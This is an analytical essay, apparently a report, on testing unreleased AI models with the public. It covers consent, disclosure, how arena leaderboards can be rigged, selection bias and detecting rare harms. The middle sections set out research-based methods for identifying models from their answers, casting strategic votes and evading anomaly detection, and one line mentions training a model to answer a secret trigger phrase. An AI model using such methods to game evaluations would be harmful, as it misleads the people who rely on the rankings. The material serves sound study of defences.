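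For one week in 2012, Facebook showed some of 689,003 users fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that users may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out.

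The legal scholar Michelle Meyer has defended such experiments, arguing that if Facebook had changed everyone's feed without measuring anything, few people would have called it research, and more people would have been exposed. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found, across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, that people often disapproved of a test comparing two policies or treatments even when they would have accepted giving either one to everybody.

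This is a good argument for testing a new layout, or two reviewed variants with different tones. The argument requires both options to be acceptable before the test, as Meyer's title makes clear. An unreviewed checkpoint doesn't meet that condition, and a small test group doesn't justify skipping the review.

A case from 2025 shows how much deception matters. Researchers at the University of Zurich let AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum for several months without telling them, and some of the accounts posed as trauma counsellors or abuse survivors. The researchers said the study would not have worked if people had known. They agreed not to publish it after the forum's moderators complained. Arena visitors are in a much better position, because they know they are talking to AI and that their votes count in a test. People in an unannounced A/B test know they are talking to AI but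 not that they are in a test.

### Would a full notice spoil the test?

Providers can reasonably object that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Users who are warned that the new version may flatter them will look for flattery and rate flattering answers lower, and a sample made up only of volunteers will contain too many enthusiasts.

A provider can tell people that they are in a test without telling them what it is testing. In an A/B test, it can show the same notice to both groups. If the notice makes everyone 5 percentage points less likely to press thumbs-up, the difference between the groups stays the same. The notice would bias the result only if it affected users of one version more than users of the other. A provider can also ask users once whether they want to join experiments, then assign the volunteers to versions at random. The comparison among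 volunteers remains fair, and the provider can check how much they differ from other users by comparing the two groups' ordinary use.

Telling users honestly what happens to their data will also change how they behave. Some will stop pasting confidential code, and the test traffic will look less like real work. The provider will lose some material, but only what its owners would not have shared if they had understood the terms.

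American research rules let an ethics board waive or alter consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable, and they call for giving participants more information afterwards where appropriate. A provider could likewise withhold its name during the test and reveal it at the end, even if it never releases the model. But it has to tell users about anything that affects their risk before they start, because they can't take back code they have already sent.

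Keeping user data for a limited time can be safer than deleting it immediately. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models because some attacks are spread over many requests, while OpenAI has previewed a safety system meant to work without retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Either approach can be reasonable if users know which one applies.

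An arena can tell visitors almost everything without weakening the blinding. It can list every company that may receive their prompts, since the list doesn't reveal whose model wrote a particular answer. On a gateway, each codename belongs to one provider, so details such as the provider's country help identify it. Describing Ox Alpha's provider as "based in China" would have left several plausible companies, and adding "on the US Entity List" would have narrowed them to very few. A provider that can't describe where the data goes without identifying itself should either give its name or choose a venue where people send less data.

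A gateway could show this notice, with invented details, before a user's first request:

> You are about to use an unreleased AI model. We will remove it by 23 September. On 30 September we will tell you who built it, even if the company never releases it. The company is based in Canada and is not on the US Entity List. It will receive everything you send, including any files your coding agent opens. It will store this data in Canada for 30 days to look for misuse and faults, then delete it. It will not use the data for training. An outside evaluator finished testing this version for dangerous abilities on 2 September. The model can still make mistakes or act without permission, so don't give it access to anything you can't restore. If the model causes harm, press "Report". We will send your report to the person at the company who can stop the test, and you will get an answer within one day.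 You may publish what you find.

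## Protecting the votes from manipulation

An arena hides the models' names, but a voter can often work out which model wrote an answer. Investigators identified Ox Alpha's maker by sending it carefully chosen prompts, and anyone can do much the same in an arena. Someone who wants a model to rise in the rankings can send prompts until it appears, vote for it whatever it wrote, and repeat. Arena tells visitors that they may submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

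A codenamed model's score is easy to manipulate because the model has few votes. Suppose it has won 500 of 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Fifty fake wins would raise its score by 400 × log10(550/500), or about 17 points, which can move it up several places in the ranking. For a model with 50,000 votes, the same gain would take 2,500 fake wins.

### Recognising a model from its answers

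*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily a voter could recognise 22 models. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but the site already discarded votes if an answer named the model.

Ordinary prompts could also reveal which model wrote an answer. For each prompt, the researchers collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by the words they used. With the best prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Maths questions and prompts in languages other than English worked particularly well.

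They then simulated an attacker on a copy of the leaderboard with 1.7 million real votes. It took 696 fake votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. The target model seldom appeared, so the attacker had to send about 65 prompts for every vote. On a site with no defences, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the classifier.

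A provider can recognise its own model much more easily than outsiders can. It can log every answer the model gives and check arena answers against the log. It could also train the model to respond to a secret phrase in a particular way. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model directly, but the arena shows them its codename after each vote, so they can slowly collect examples of its answers.

### Votes between two other models

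An attacker can also change a model's ranking without voting on that model. Suppose models A and B have each been compared with model C in 100 votes. A won 60 of those votes and B won 64. On the Arena scale, A is 400 × log10(60/40) = 70 points above C, and B is 400 × log10(64/36) = 100 points above C, so B leads A by 30 points.

Somebody now adds seven fake votes for C over B. B's record against C becomes 64 wins and 43 losses, which puts B only 69 points above C. This moves A ahead of B, although nobody has cast a new vote on A. The same seven votes would move A ahead even if A and B had also been compared 100 times and split those votes evenly.

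Surprising votes move scores the most. The software sets the scores to make each model's predicted wins match its actual wins, so the effect of a vote depends on how much the result differs from the prediction. If a strong model has an 85% chance of beating a weak one, a win puts it 0.15 wins ahead of the prediction and a loss puts it 0.85 behind, so one fake loss cancels nearly six honest wins.

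Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. Voting only in the target's own battles wastes most prompts, because the site had more than 190 models and each appeared in only about 1% of battles. Their simulated attacker instead identified both models in every battle and cast whichever vote most helped the target catch the model just above it. Assuming perfect identification, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only in the target's battles. The targets rose five or six places even when they never appeared. Some gains took only a few hundred votes, but the targets started at about 92nd place on average, so these results are weak evidence about the top of the leaderboard.

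### Voting, prompting and nomination

In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues added two attacks that don't require false votes. They tested both on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models.

They started from the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Political scientists know this rule is easy to manipulate, and earlier research had shown that the Bradley–Terry model in effect follows it.

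For example, suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins by three points to two. A's supporters then nominate C. The first three voters rank the candidates B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. A now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

In strategic nomination, an attacker raises a target model's arena ranking by adding copies of another model that the target beats easily but its rivals don't. In strategic prompting, the attacker asks only about things the target does well and votes honestly on the answers. In strategic voting, the attacker casts false votes, including on battles that don't involve the target.

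| Attack | Most the attacker could add | Largest gain | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the best vote calculated each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places | Verified logins, checks for voters who always help one model, limits on prompting without voting |
| Voting by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places | The same |
| Prompting | 10,000 battles | 15 places | Group similar prompts and weight the groups evenly |
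| Nomination | 10 copies of a model | 15 places | Refuse batches of similar models, give less weight to wins by weak models |
| Nomination and prompting | Both of the above | 45 places | Both of the above |

The simple rule is to vote for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse model, which lowers the scores of the strong models above the target. With this rule, 15 target models reached the top five, compared with eight under the method that calculated every vote. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes.

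These results assume that the attacker can recognise the models, which Fleisig and colleagues tested separately. When their method picked out the answers most likely to be a given model's, it was right more than 80% of the time for most open models, but only 40% to 50% of the time for three OpenAI models, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time. An attacker who misidentifies the models that often would need more votes.

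Combining nomination and prompting raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten. Nomination alone raised models by fewer than three places on average.

The prompting results probably overstate how many places a model could gain. The researchers found the language in which each model ranked best, counting any language with at least 20 battles, then added copies of those battles. One model rose from 38th place to 23rd on Croatian prompts, and another from 46th to 32nd on Scots. With so few battles, a model can rank well in a language by luck, and copying the battles counts the lucky results again. Models whose best language had fewer battles tended to gain more. A real attacker would have to write new Croatian prompts, and the model might lose those battles. But grouping prompts by type, such as maths or creative writing, still gave gains of up to 14 places, so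 the attack doesn't depend on rare languages.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to a leaderboard's total votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as their data, so a gain that took 2,000 false votes in the experiment would take about 100,000 there. Arena's code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the experiment, so the same gain would take fewer false votes on them than on the text leaderboard.

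The proposed defences have drawbacks. To make strategic nomination harder, the researchers ranked models by how often they won and gave the wins of the model in place *r* a weight of (1 − β) + β/*r*, where β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0.75, the largest gain from nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The correction also changes the ranking even when no one is manipulating it. Some evidence from real elections suggests that this kind of weighting helps. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count and Nauru a version with weights of 1/*r*, and strategic nomination seems to work much less well in Nauru.

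Giving groups of prompts equal weight could make manipulation easier. If a handful of Scots prompts counted as much as all the English ones, an attacker would need only a few votes in Scots. Fixing each language's share at its usual level would be safer.

### First place can depend on two votes

Even without an attacker, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader, and found that two were enough. In both votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

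*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested reversing votes and adding new ones. On the same data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Its method had to remove five votes to change the leader, while Huang, Shen and colleagues had needed to remove only two, so it doesn't always find the smallest set.

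These results are less serious than they appear. The top two models were versions of the same product and almost tied, so it hardly mattered which came first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test that required the lower-ranked model to finish ahead by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter test took 12 reversed votes. Thirty random changes had almost no effect on the ranking, so careless voting is much less dangerous than votes chosen to change the ranking.

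The ranking from MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the experts and the questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and larger gaps between them may explain as much of the robustness.

Removing a whole model can change the rankings more than removing a few votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

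### The defences and their limits

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest judging a defence by what it adds to the attacker's bill:

cost = accounts needed × price of an account + prompts × price of a prompt + cost of the classifier

Requiring users to log in makes accounts more expensive for an attacker, and limiting the prompts per account means the attacker needs more accounts. In one simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 45,000 prompts, which would require 450 accounts if each could send 100. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, raises the price of each prompt.

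A site can also ignore repeated prompts, which forces an attacker to train a classifier for each new prompt. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues removed most of this extra cost by training one classifier that also worked on new prompts. For three models on the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers to prompts that were not in its training data.

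Anomaly tests compare a visitor's votes with those expected from honest voters. They catch an attacker who always favours one model and votes at random when that model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those cases. A site could publish slightly altered scores to catch anyone who copies them, but this would make its leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues lowered the detection rate to 20% by making about a fifth of the attacker's votes normal, which reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

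Another tested defense discarded any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained about six places in the ranking, and the filter also threw out honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30 battles in 100.

By January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast people could send requests, and a system for detecting malicious users. It was also adding login and CAPTCHAs. In its old policy, LMArena listed Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, as a concern, and it planned more statistical checks. Arena's current policy mentions none of these defences. The company may still use them, and keeping the details secret makes them harder to evade, but outsiders can't tell how well they work or how many votes they remove.

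Arena says publicly that votes cast after it reveals the models' names don't count. Its rule against trying to identify a model stops someone who asks for the model's name, but probably not someone who asks an ordinary maths question and uses a classifier to identify the model from its answer. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models keep answering follow-up prompts until the visitor votes, so an attacker can test them several times before voting.

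Arena limits nomination by accepting only "first-party foundation models" on its leaderboard, so a company shouldn't be able to list copies of somebody else's model. It could still release several similar models of its own. Fleisig and colleagues know of no leaderboard that protects against strategic nomination or prompting.

### Has anyone rigged an arena?

There appears to be no documented case of a provider rigging an arena's votes. The attacks described here used copies of old data, and Fleisig and colleagues chose not to try theirs on a live site for ethical reasons. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard, but that statement is nearly two years old, and a careful attacker would have left few traces. Arena's changelog for April to October 2026 lists no removal of rigged votes.

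People can bet on which company will lead LMArena's ranking, which gives bettors a reason to manipulate the votes. LMArena has argued that its votes are trustworthy because voters have "no payment or external incentive", which is true of most visitors but not of those who bet. One person claimed online to have used a script to cast votes and to have won more than $10,000 on such bets. LMArena replied that its protections would have stopped a simple script. The post has since disappeared, and neither side published enough evidence to show whether the claim was true.

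Providers have a strong motive to manipulate the votes, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. An honest provider should tell its staff not to vote while its codenamed model is on an arena, because employees who recognise the model and vote for it out of loyalty would also bias the company's own evidence.

### Signs of a fragile ranking

Honest votes can produce a fragile ranking, so fragility isn't evidence of cheating. But a fragile ranking is easier to rig, and a company that boasts about its place in one is claiming more than the votes support.

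The first thing to check is the margin of error beside each score. If the ranges for first and second place overlap, the two models are best treated as tied. False votes can also easily lift a model that sits just below a cluster of rivals. In the *Leaderboard Hacking* experiments, the number of rivals up to 50 points above a model best predicted how far false votes could lift it.

The number of votes also matters, especially for a new model on a specialised leaderboard, and so does the mix of prompts. If a model is fifth in English and 30th in Spanish, a change in who visits the site could move its overall rank without anyone cheating.

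Anyone with the vote data can look for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. If removing a handful of votes is enough, the leader's advantage is negligible. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran their check on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop. Outsiders can't always run it on the current ranking, because LMArena promised in 2025 to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard, but Arena now promises only "a fraction of the data".

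Rule changes can also move a model's rank. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that start inside ordinary chats, and warned that scores might shift slightly. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July.

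## Choosing the best of several variants

A score can also be too high even when every vote is honest. A provider often has several variants of a model that perform about equally well, one slightly better at maths, say, and another at conversation. It can enter them all on an arena under codenames, wait for the private results and release the one that scored highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants. It probably gives the provider a model that voters like better, but a score that overstates the improvement.

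Suppose a provider enters the same model 27 times under 27 codenames, and each copy gets 1,000 votes. The copies are equally good, but their scores differ because some happen to get easier prompts or more generous voters. The highest score is partly due to luck, so publishing only that score makes the model look better than it is.

A single variant's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest score among 27 variants is nearly always too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

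### How much luck adds

The size of the effect depends on how noisy each score is. Against an equally strong opponent, every vote is like a coin toss. After *n* votes, the percentage of wins has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of 50/√*n*. Near an even split, each extra percentage point of wins adds about 6.95 Arena points under the Bradley–Terry formula, so:

standard error of a score ≈ 6.95 × 50/√*n* ≈ 347/√*n* points

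That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

The highest of N scores lies above their average by a multiple of this error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the multiple is 0.56 for two scores, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each will score about 2.00 × 11 = 22 points too high on average. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the excess is 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points.

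The bias grows slowly as variants are added. At 1,000 votes each, going from 27 variants to 50 adds less than three points. Quadrupling the votes per variant would have a larger effect, halving the 22-point bias to 11.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues derive the same standard error but multiply it by √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high unless N is enormous. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, they get 17.7 points. Arena simulated that case for its 2025 reply to the paper and got about 11. Ties may explain why Arena's figure is lower than the 14 points calculated above. A tie that counts as half a win for each side adds less noise than a win or a loss, and if 35% of votes were ties, that calculation would give about 11.5.

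So the two sides differ by only about seven points when the variants are identical. They disagree more about non-identical variants and how many of them providers test.

### Counting the codenames

Outsiders normally can't see how many variants a provider has tried. To find out, Singh and colleagues wrote a script that opened Chatbot Arena in a browser and ran about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025, 5,864 in total. The script asked both models "Who are you?" and recorded their answers alongside the codenames that the site revealed after the vote. It also asked an easy question that both models should get right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discarded these votes anyway, because the models had named themselves.

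They used this method to attribute 10 codenames to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. A smaller scrape of the site's vision arena turned up 16 more from Meta. They couldn't assign another 14 codenames to anyone. Singh and colleagues write in their NeurIPS abstract that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

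The count of 27 is good evidence but not exact. Most of the models counted as Meta's gave consistent answers many times, but two, unicorn-engine-4 and unicorn-engine-7, gave only one identifying answer each. Another company's model could also name Meta if it was built on Meta's open Llama weights. The count could instead be too low, because the script sampled a small part of the site's traffic and could easily have missed a codename that rarely appeared. Arena disputes several of the paper's numbers in its detailed reply, but not this one.

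The count also doesn't show how Meta chose which variant to release. Some of the 27 may have been successive checkpoints, each replacing the last, and Meta may have relied on other tests to decide. Luck inflates an arena score only if that score helped decide which variant to release. Singh and colleagues argue that arena scores often do affect this decision, because the last few candidates tend to be good at different things and a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle the choice.

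They also point to a week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a second Google model took the lead on the 21st. A company can't train a new model from scratch in seven days, so Google was probably testing several variants in parallel. The episode is weaker evidence that luck decided the order.

Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases, which stops providers from "just reporting the highest score they received". As Willison objected at the time, this does not answer the criticism, because the provider can release whichever variant scored highest.

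Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Singh, Nan and several of their co-authors worked at Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its rivals, and they learned of the private tests from the site's organisers in November 2024. Other co-authors were at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers were defending the site's reputation, and within five months they were selling evaluations to the same large laboratories.

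The two sides also disagree about whether small developers had the same chance to test several variants. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could submit several. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that anybody could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The Cohere figure is a weak defence, because Cohere had never tested a private variant before the study and entered at least some of the nine as part of it. A written policy also helps only developers who realise what it permits, and Arena has since written permission to submit several variants into its policy.

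### Two live experiments

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. In March 2025 they entered one small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different codenames without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They entered only two copies to limit their use of voters' time.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the paper had omitted these margins even though Arena had supplied them. The later version gives them as about ±21 points for each copy. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time, so the result was not unusual.

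But this reply supports the critics. They knew the copies were identical and argued that a provider may keep the better of two noisy results. With two copies and these margins, doing so gains about 6 points on average.

In the second experiment, they entered two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, and two equally good variants would end up at least that far apart only about 3% of the time. The margins for the individual scores overlap again, at roughly 27 points either way for the first and 20 for the second, but overlap is a poor test because it would take an unlikely combination of errors in opposite directions to bring the two scores together.

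So voters probably did like one of the second pair more than the other. But the evidence is weaker because Singh and colleagues described the two numbers as the "extreme ends" of the scores they obtained. If they picked the widest gap from several readings, part of the 38-point difference comes from selection too.

### Real differences and luck

For variants that differ, two passages in the preprint give different estimates of the gain from selection: about 100 points after testing 10 variants, and about 50 points after testing 20. Both can't come from the same simulation, because the highest score should rise with the number of variants. The conference abstract gives neither figure.

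The two estimates imply very different spreads in the variants' scores. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 requires only about 27. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena correctly objected that the original simulation had simply drawn numbers from a bell curve and that the result was "entirely driven" by the width chosen for that curve. The later text describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley–Terry model, which resolves one of Arena's objections, but anyone who simulates variants still has to assume how much they differ.

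Arena's other, more important objection was that the simulation mixed up luck in a score with real differences between variants, and that helping a provider find its best variant "is part of a benchmark's job".

An example shows how much each contributes. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. Singh and colleagues use the same 20 points for an illustration in their appendix, and their Aya-Vision-32B pair would suggest about 24, though one pair is hardly enough to go on. The measured scores spread more widely than the true ones because chance errors add to the real differences. Independent spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

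√(20² + 11²) ≈ 22.8 points

The highest measured score will therefore be about 2.00 × 22.8 ≈ 46 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20² / (20² + 11²), or 77%, of the total variance, so on average about 77% of this lead is real, which is 35 points, and the other 11 points are luck.

Each score is just as noisy here as it was with identical copies, but luck contributes half as much because the winner now depends mostly on quality rather than on luck alone.

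| Variants tested, 1,000 votes each | Excess if all are identical | Lead if true scores differ by 20 points | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 50 | 25 | 51 | 39 | 12 |

This settles much of the dispute. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each at about 56 points. They call all of it bias and say that most of it would remain however many votes the site collected. With the exact multiple, the gain is about 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. The 43 points would remain because the chosen variant really is that much more popular than the average one, so Arena was right that they are not an error in the score.

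A provider that tests 27 variants and releases the best ends up far higher on the leaderboard than one that releases an average variant untested. Arena was therefore wrong to describe the boost from such testing as "minimal", since only the part due to luck is small.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated companies. Company A's models are weaker on average, but A finishes higher because it tests several in private and publishes the best, while company B submits only one. Suppose B's typical variant is 20 points stronger than A's, and A picks the best of ten after 3,000 votes each. The true strength of A's chosen variant will be about 29 points above A's average, and so about 9 points above B's typical variant. The leaderboard then ranks the two models correctly by voter preference, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a ranking of the companies. The result is also unfair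 to B if B didn't know it could test several variants too.

### What the real part consists of

A chosen variant with a real lead of 35 points would win about 55% of votes against the average variant. This lead measures voters' preference, and voters reward flattery, confidence and length as well as quality. Variants often differ in those respects.

Selection can therefore make a model more flattering even if nobody intends it. In the example, the chosen variant is about 35/20 = 1.75 standard deviations above average in its appeal to voters. If appeal and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 across the variants, the chosen one will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in flattery, or more flattering than about four in five variants. Collecting more votes makes this worse, because the provider then identifies the most appealing variant more reliably.

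To limit the damage, a provider should first drop every variant that fails its safety and accuracy tests, and then use votes to choose among the rest. It should also test the winner for flattery again, since voters may have favored flattering answers.

### Taking the luck out

The most reliable way to remove selection bias is to choose the variant with one set of votes and score it with another, because luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. With 2,000 new votes, the chosen variant's score would have a standard error of 7.8 points.

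This works fully only if the arena discards the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, the bias shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. An excess of 11 points from 1,000 votes falls to about 4 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 1 point after 10,000. Arena argued in 2025 that the bias "quickly goes to zero" because it constantly collects new votes. That is a fair description of pooling for a popular model, which gets new votes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled on the day after its launch. The bias will last longer on a specialised leaderboard with few voters. Even for a popular model, the launch announcement and news stories may quote the first score.

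A provider that wants an unbiased score for its own decision can split its votes before looking at them. In the example, it would choose among the 27 variants using 500 votes each, then score the winner on its other 500. Choosing with fewer votes is noisier, so the real gain would fall from 35 points to about 32. The final score would have a standard error of 15.5 points. A better plan is to give every variant a few hundred votes, drop the weakest, and use the remaining votes on the best few, with some reserved for the final score.

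In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used splitting to measure the winner's curse on ordinary benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks. They ranked the models on half the tasks, scored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. The top model's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points.

They also developed a correction that needs no new data. The software draws a smaller random sample from the benchmark's tasks, with repeats allowed, and ranks the models again. It measures how far the winner's score in that sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. It then averages this excess over thousands of samples, scales the average down because the samples are smaller than the benchmark, and subtracts the result from the published top score. In the splitting test, this reduced the error from 2.38 points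 to 0.73.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, the correction lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute this 0.9-point difference to luck, and it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025.

Their work also shows that the model in first place probably got lucky even if every provider submitted exactly one model, because its score is the highest of all the entrants' noisy scores. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had 173 entrants. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, calibrated its simulations to a public leaderboard of open models and found that the reported winner was truly the best at most 58% of the time. It found the same instability in a simulation of Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues' method would need adapting for an arena, which has no fixed set of tasks.

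Statistical shrinkage is a simpler correction for a provider's own variants. It pulls each score toward the average of all the variants by the share of the variance that is noise:

corrected score = average + 0.77 × (measured score − average)

The 0.77 is the 77% from the example, so a variant that measures 46 points above average gets a corrected lead of 35. A provider can estimate the share from its own results by subtracting the expected noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. This is workable with 27 variants, but with three the estimate would be nearly worthless. Shrinkage also understates the lead of a variant that really is exceptional, because the formula treats part of that lead as luck. Only Arena and the provider can apply it, since it requires the scores of the unreleased variants.

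### Caps and publication

Singh and colleagues want Arena to set a strict public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each provider. In the example, this cap would cut the luck in the winning score from 11 points to about 4, but it would also cut the real gain from 35 points to 15, so voters would get a model they liked less. A cap on simultaneous tests would also be easy to get around, because a provider could test three variants in each of nine rounds. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover every variant tested for one release, and Arena would need a rule for deciding which variants belong to the same release.

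A cap would also leave more votes for other models, because testing 27 variants with 1,000 votes each uses at least 27,000 battles.

The other main proposal is to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it. Readers could then work out how much of a lead was luck, and a provider would gain nothing by hiding its failures. Willison asked for something similar, a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its maker tried and the scores of the unreleased ones.

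Providers would object that this exposes unfinished work and tells competitors what they are building. Some might move to a less demanding arena. Arena could avoid most of these problems by publishing the scores only once the model launches, without the codenames. The footnote might then read "best of 27 variants, 1,000 votes each, standard deviation 23 points". Readers could estimate from those numbers that a measured lead of 46 points over the average variant probably reflected a true lead of about 35.

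The footnote would not need to include variants the provider tried elsewhere. If a provider picks a variant in its own A/B test and enters only that one in the arena, luck in the selection does not inflate the variant's arena score, because the choice did not depend on arena votes.

### What Arena has changed

In its 2025 reply, Arena announced a plan to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. A provider with exactly ten identical variants and 2,000 votes for each could have gained about 12 points by luck without getting the label.

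The current policy is better in this respect because Arena's preliminary label now applies even if the provider tried only one variant. But the policy no longer sets a fixed number of fresh votes. It doesn't specify how many are enough to remove the label, or whether Arena then discards the votes from before the release.

The minimum number of votes for each model has also fallen, from the 3,000 assumed in Arena's technical note to 1,000. With 1,000 votes, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high instead of 14, though most tests run longer.

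Arena has not capped the number of variants a provider can test or agreed to publish the scores of unreleased ones. In 2025 it said that the number was up to each provider and that it tried to satisfy all requests within its capacity, The Decoder reported. The leaderboard policy still doesn't require Arena to disclose how many variants a released model beat or how many votes each received.

Arena could also show how much real variants differ, which neither side's simulation could do. It has the results of hundreds of private tests and could publish the typical spread among one provider's variants without naming any company or model.

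## Detecting harm in a small test and deciding whether to launch

Once a provider has picked a variant, it still has to decide whether to launch it. By then the variant may have talked to a few thousand members of the public without any sign of harm. How much this should reassure the provider depends on how rare the harm would be and whether anyone was looking for it.

### What a clean test rules out

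Suppose a model does some kind of harm in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A provider that sees no harm in *n* conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

Even if testers find no harm in 3,000 conversations, the model could still be doing harm in 1 of every 1,000. On a product with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 100,000 cases a day. This estimate is valid only if someone would have noticed every case in the test, which is unlikely when the test only collects votes.

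A provider needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. One case isn't enough to show whether the new model is worse than the old one.

Conversations from the same person aren't independent. Someone with a delusion may bring it up in thirty conversations, while a hundred other users never mention one. For harms that depend on the user's state of mind, the provider should count people rather than conversations, because 3,000 conversations with 100 users are much weaker evidence than 3,000 with 3,000 users.

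### Comparing the new model with the old

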